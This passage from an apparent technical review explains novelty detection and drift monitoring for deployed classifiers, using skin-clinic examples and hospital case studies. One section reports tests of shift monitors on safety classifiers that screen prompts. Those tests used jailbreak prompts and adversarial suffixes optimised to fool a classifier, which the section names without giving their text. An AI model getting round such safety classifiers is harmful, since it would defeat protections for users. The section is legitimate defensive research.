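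WARDEN is also so strict that it may store nothing. With batches of 64 inputs, a reserve of 1,500 and a 10% limit on the expected share of wrong entries, it can't add anything unless at least nine inputs in the same batch qualify. If 1% of photographs show rashes and those photographs arrive evenly, this will almost never happen.

WARDEN makes updating safe, but its store did not improve detection. WARDEN ranks inputs with the original, unchanging score, so its AUROC is the same as without updates. It uses the store only to raise additional flags, and reserves half the permitted false alarm rate for them. The median gain from these flags was zero, while using the full rate for the original score would have raised the detection rate by a median of 11 percentage points.

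### When the threshold stays fixed

A detector that never updates can instead raise too many false alarms. Balachandran set thresholds on training data to give a false alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on new inputs of familiar kinds averaged 19.4%. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave an average rate of 10.0%.

The features of the test inputs were more spread out than those of the training inputs. Correcting for a change in their average didn't help. Correcting for both average and spread removed about 75% of the excess when the true values were known, but only 38% when the detector had to estimate them from the stream.

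This result shows a gap between training and test data rather than a change over months of use. Part of the gap may arise because some of the networks were trained on the same inputs used to set the threshold. Calibrating on held-out old data, as conformal methods do, would remove that part of the gap but would not protect against a later background shift.

Balachandran's second repair, CDC, resets the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs. It works as follows:

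1. It computes conformal p-values for the recent inputs, using the old data as the reserve. If nothing had changed, half of them would be above 0.5.
2. It estimates the novel share as 1 − (share of p-values above 0.5)/0.5, then adds a margin for sampling error. Call the result π_up.
3. It sets the threshold to flag a share α(1−π_up) of the recent inputs, minus another margin for sampling error.

If π_up is at least as large as π, the false alarm rate is at most α. Familiar inputs make up a share 1−π of the stream, so even if every flag were false,

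false alarm rate ≤ α(1−π_up)/(1−π) ≤ α

Suppose 45% of the clinic's recent photographs have p-values above 0.5. The estimated novel share is 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 10%, so without margins the clinic would flag 9% of photographs. With 4,000 photographs and 95% confidence, π_up is 14% and the clinic flags 6.4%. With 300 photographs, the margins are so large that it flags none. At 100 photographs a day, collecting 4,000 would take the clinic 40 days.

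Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where the old threshold gave at least 1.2 times the permitted false alarm rate and at most 10% of inputs were novel. The false alarm rate stayed below 10% in every run and averaged 4.2%. The median detection rate was 67% of what the same score could achieve with a threshold set on labelled familiar inputs, and 63% in the replication.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. One is that the recent inputs are independent draws from the current stream, which is false when novel inputs arrive in bursts. CDC still met its limit in all 840 bursty runs, but the version of the theorem that allows for bursts needs a much larger margin. With 4,000 inputs in bursts of up to 100, the margin is about 0.4, and a detector that applied it would flag nothing.

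The other assumption is that π_up is high enough to be an upper limit on π, which CDC needs. With no drift, the formula in step 2 gives only a *lower* limit, as does the earlier estimate based on accepted inputs. Drift that makes familiar inputs look more unusual raises the estimate, but the designer can't check without labels whether the increase is large enough.

The damage is small when few inputs are novel. If the share of novel inputs, π, is 10% and the estimate π_up is wrongly zero, the false alarm rate can reach at most 0.10/0.90 = 11.1%. A designer can also replace the estimate with a fixed cap on π, such as 10%. The guarantee then holds whatever the novel inputs look like, as long as π stays below the cap.

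CDC is unsuitable when novel inputs are common. If half the inputs are novel, it flags at most 5% of the stream, so it can catch at most 10% of the novel inputs, however good the score is.

### Drift and novelty can look the same

Balachandran also proves that some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. Suppose the clinic's old threshold flags 10% of old photographs. In world A, no new disease has appeared, but a new lamp makes more moles look unusual. In world B, the moles look the same as before, but 5% of photographs show a rash that looks exactly like the most unusual tenth of the old photographs. The table shows what 1,000 new photographs contain on average in each world.

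| | Familiar, above the old threshold | Novel, above the old threshold | Familiar, below the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 145 | 0 | 855 |
| World B | 95 | 50 | 855 |

In both worlds, 145 photographs score above the old threshold, and we can choose the drift in world A so that their scores have the same distribution as in world B. The unlabelled data are then identical, so any method that uses only these data must behave the same way in both worlds.

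To keep the false alarm rate at 10% in world A, the method can flag at most 100 of the 145 photographs. In world B, the rashes are spread among the 145 in the same way as the moles, so the method catches at most 69% of them (100/145). With labels, the clinic could have kept the old threshold in world B and caught every rash.

In general, the share of the stream above the old threshold is π + α(1−π), and the method may flag a share α, so the detection rate in world B is at most

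α / (π + α(1−π))

With α = 0.1, this limit is 92% when π is 1%, 69% when π is 5% and 53% when π is 10%.

The rashes in world B are irreducible, because they never look like the other nine-tenths of the old photographs. The clinic could therefore calculate π exactly, as 1 − 0.855/0.9 = 5%, if it knew that its familiar photographs had not changed. It cannot do so when those photographs may have drifted.

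CDC may not be nearly optimal, even though its 67% is close to the 69% limit. The limit applies to novel inputs that look exactly like unusual familiar ones. The novel inputs in the experiments did not, so better methods could get well above 69% on them. Part of CDC's loss comes from its sampling margins, since a version without the margin on π kept 71%.

A cap on π would limit the loss, but the clinic still couldn't tell which world it was in. If the clinic knew that at most 1% of photographs could show a new disease, this argument would rule out only detection rates above 92%.

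Labels would settle the question, and a few may be enough. In world B, about a third of the photographs above the old threshold show rashes. If a dermatologist examined ten of them at random, the chance of finding no rash would be 1.5%. But a real clinic could face drift and a new disease at the same time, and would need more labels to measure each.

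## Can monitoring the whole stream show that a classifier is failing?

Monitoring the whole stream can show that a classifier's inputs or scores have changed, sometimes within a few dozen inputs. But a changed stream doesn't always mean more mistakes, and a guarantee about the error rate requires correct labels for some deployment inputs. Unlike a novelty detector, which decides whether to flag a single input, a stream monitor decides whether the latest hundred or thousand inputs, as a group, differ from the old ones.

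Suppose the skin clinic's novelty scores follow N(0,1) until a new lamp raises every score by 0.2. The clinic can't detect this change from a single photograph, because a photograph taken under the new lamp scores higher than an old one only 56% of the time. But the average of 1,000 old scores typically differs from 0 by only about 0.03, so an average of 0.2 over 1,000 new photographs is clear evidence of a change. It doesn't show that the classifier is failing, because the classifier may still label moles as accurately as before.

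### Comparing a window with the old data

A common monitor applies the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* (KS) test to a sliding window, which holds the most recent scores. Let F_win(s) be the share of scores in the window that are at most s, and F_ref(s) the same share in a fixed sample of old scores. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max_s |F_win(s) − F_ref(s)|

With the new lamp, the true gap is largest at s = 0.1, where 54% of old scores and 46% of new ones lie below s, so D is about 0.08. If the clinic has 10,000 old scores and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, the threshold for D is about 0.137 with a window of 100 and 0.045 with a window of 1,000. A window of 100 would often miss the change. A window of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal it, but takes longer to fill with new photographs.

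The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the clinic runs the test on a separate batch of photographs every day for a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows the same effect in a simulation, where a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when checked once but soon exceeded it when checked after every new input.

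The clinic could divide the 5% among all its future tests, for example by giving test k a share of 6/(π²k²), since these shares add up to 1. But the thirtieth test could then have a false alarm rate of only 0.003%, so it would miss most moderate changes.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A better solution is a test that allows the designer to look at the result after every input and stop at any time. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain such tests as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that conformal p-values will be small, as they are when inputs look unusual. After each p-value p, it can multiply its wealth by

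1.5 − p

If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise it from 1 to about 125.

A sequence of fair bets is called a *martingale*. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. So if the clinic raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the monitor, however often someone checks it. Practical versions spread the wealth over several bets, including bets on large p-values.

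The guarantee requires p-values that are independent when nothing has changed. Early versions of *WATCH* omitted a condition required for weighted p-values to be independent. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and it doesn't affect their experiments.

### Harmful and harmless changes

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to changes in the data whether or not they reduce the classifier's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts, only one of which seriously reduced accuracy, and the martingales behaved similarly in both. When the change happened before monitoring began, martingales that compared new inputs only with earlier ones in the same stream didn't detect it.

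Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the error rate directly. The designer chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and the method works as follows:

1. Use labelled old data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old error rate.
2. As labels arrive for deployment inputs, keep updating a lower confidence bound on the new error rate. This bound must be valid at all times at once.
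3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Suppose the clinic's classifier mislabels 10% of 1,000 old photographs, and the upper bound on its old error rate is 12.5%. The clinic raises an alarm once it is confident that the new error rate is above 17.5%.

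The method allows any kind of shift, including one that continues during monitoring, but then the test concerns the average error rate since monitoring began. If the error rate is 10% for 900 photographs and then jumps to 30% for the next 100, the average is still only 12%. The designer can avoid this dilution by starting a new test at every input, but this gives a weaker guarantee, which only ensures that false alarms are far enough apart on average.

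Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored a classifier of handwritten digits and treated a 10-point rise in the error rate as harmful. Of the corruptions they tried, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the least serious to a person. They also tested three levels of fog on photographs, and only the thickest consistently did significant harm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected delay before an alarm when the error rate rises more.

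A new class can easily be too rare to push the overall error rate past the tolerance. If the clinic's classifier gets every rash wrong and still misclassifies 10% of familiar photographs, the true error rate exceeds 15% only when rashes make up more than 5.6% of all photographs. If they make up 1%, the error rate is only 10.9%. A monitor of overall accuracy therefore can't replace a detector that checks each input for novelty.

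### What can be tested without labels?

*WATCH* also uses labels, but it is designed not to raise an alarm for shifts that the system can correct by reweighting the old data, as weighted conformal methods do. Its main martingale raises an alarm if the correct labels for similar inputs have changed, or if the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps identify the cause. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme covariate shift. If only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed.

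Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. An increase in young adult patients would be harmless if the model already predicts well for them. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would harm the model's predictions, but the patients' ages might stay the same, and then no test that uses only ages could detect the change.

On three datasets where the relationship between inputs and labels changed, *WATCH* took an average of 116 to 190 inputs to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. *WATCH* may be faster partly because its task is easier, since a martingale can respond to any change in the scores and doesn't have to establish that errors have increased. An ordinary martingale was about as fast as *WATCH*, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

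The table compares what the tests need and what their alarms mean.

| Monitor | Labels from deployment | What an alarm indicates | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window KS test on scores | None | Scores have changed | Holds for one test; repeated use needs calibration |
| Martingale on inputs | None | Inputs have changed | At most 1/c over the whole stream |
| *WATCH* | Needed | Labelling has changed, or reweighting has failed | At most 1/c over the whole stream |
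| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Needed, but may arrive late | Error rate has risen beyond the tolerance | At most the chosen rate over the whole stream |

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) considers disagreement between models as a substitute for labels. According to the paper, some methods that estimate errors without labels assume that errors have increased, so they raise many false alarms when a shift is harmless.

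### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a sliding-window KS monitor on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. The tests covered five types of shift: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful requests inside long texts, real jailbreak prompts and prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier.

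Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values. This threshold accounts for repeated testing, but only over streams of about the same length.

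In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. The other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms, since every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. For example, paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a much larger one.

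These results show that the monitor detects changes in scores, which, as Leong acknowledges, is different from detecting a loss of accuracy. The prompts before the shift were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a perfect safety classifier would set off the alarm by correctly giving the second group higher scores.

The change was also abrupt and complete. In a simulation where only some of the traffic shifted, shifted prompts had to make up at least 20% of the traffic for the monitor to detect them in 80% of runs. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts to do so. The test may not be reliable on varied traffic, because its false alarm rate was about 7% in one run and close to 100% in another.

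The KS monitor also raised more false alarms on mixed harmless traffic. In a test on DeBERTa only, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong combined ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. A monitor therefore needs a reference sample that resembles deployment traffic, including its harmless variety.

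Leong also compared the KS monitor with a betting test. With the same 500 reference scores, the KS monitor was faster, needing 27.5 prompts on average against 35.7 for the betting test. The betting test has a guarantee over the whole stream, but only if the designer knows the true average of the old scores. Estimating that average from 500 scores raised the false alarm rate in simulations from at most 0.8% to between 1.0% and 4.5%.

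### When reweighting silently stops working

After an alarm, Leong tried to adapt the system with weighted conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels, and aimed for 90% of these sets to contain the correct label. Leong estimated the density ratios by training a domain discriminator on 768 to 4,096 features.

For three of the four safety classifiers, the discriminator separated old and new prompts perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the minimum weight of 0.1. Weighting all the old prompts equally is no better than leaving them unweighted, so the adaptation did almost nothing. The usual warning sign is a drop in the effective sample size, which happens when a few inputs dominate. Because the weights were equal, it stayed at its maximum of 300.

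Reducing the features to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, partly fixed this. On jailbreak prompts, the share of sets containing the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 both models' weights did. Leong didn't test whether the fix restores coverage under the other shifts. Coverage isn't guaranteed even where the fix worked, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so more than the distribution of inputs had changed.

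### Monitoring in hospitals

Hospital records provide a more realistic test of whether detected changes matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and their monitor compared the model's outputs on old and new patients without using labels.

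An upgrade to a common heart test, troponin, caused no detectable shift at two hospitals. At another hospital, the monitor detected changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests. Both changes reduced the model's performance for some groups of patients. After the change in orders for one of the tests, BNP, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

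The choice of window also mattered, because a long window can average out a short disruption. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe monitoring in use at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 radiology algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff check weekly for changes in scan settings and patient characteristics, using KS tests and control charts. They also receive an alert when a new scanner model appears.

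A simpler check revealed two important failures: the weekly count of how often each algorithm ran fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case, the description attached to scans changed, so the software stopped sending them to the algorithm. In the other, changes to the computer systems had the same effect. A test on the algorithms' scores couldn't have found either problem, because there were no new scores to test.

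A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround time was 44 minutes instead of 19. Cook and colleagues can therefore show how much staff time some failures take up, which a drift statistic alone does not measure.

### What a detector adds to a safety case

In industries such as transport, developers often have to justify deployment with a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The conditions the safety case covers are called the *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, these might include the country, the road types and the heaviest permitted rain.

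Hodge and colleagues, in their review of safety assurance for autonomous systems, explain how novelty detection can support this argument at each stage of a system's life:

- When developers write the requirements, they can set a measurable target, such as a minimum detection rate at a given false alarm rate, instead of asking for "a robust detector".
- While they collect data, a detector can help them find gaps in the coverage of the intended domain and examples that don't belong there.
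- Before release, results from the detector can form part of the acceptance criteria.
- During operation, it can provide evidence that the assumptions of the safety case still hold. Besides triggering a fallback or retraining, an alarm can lead developers to revise the safety case itself.

An input can be unfamiliar to the model without being outside the approved domain. The review gives the example of a car built for European roads. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's domain, while a rare European sign may be inside it but not something the model has learned. A detector might flag both, but the European sign reveals a gap in training that developers need to fix.

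Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%, and the effect of a missed input depends on what the rest of the system does next. Frequent false alarms also slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it. Not every novel input is dangerous, since a car may handle an unfamiliar situation well. But if the situation is outside the operational design domain, the safety case provides no assurance that the car will handle it.
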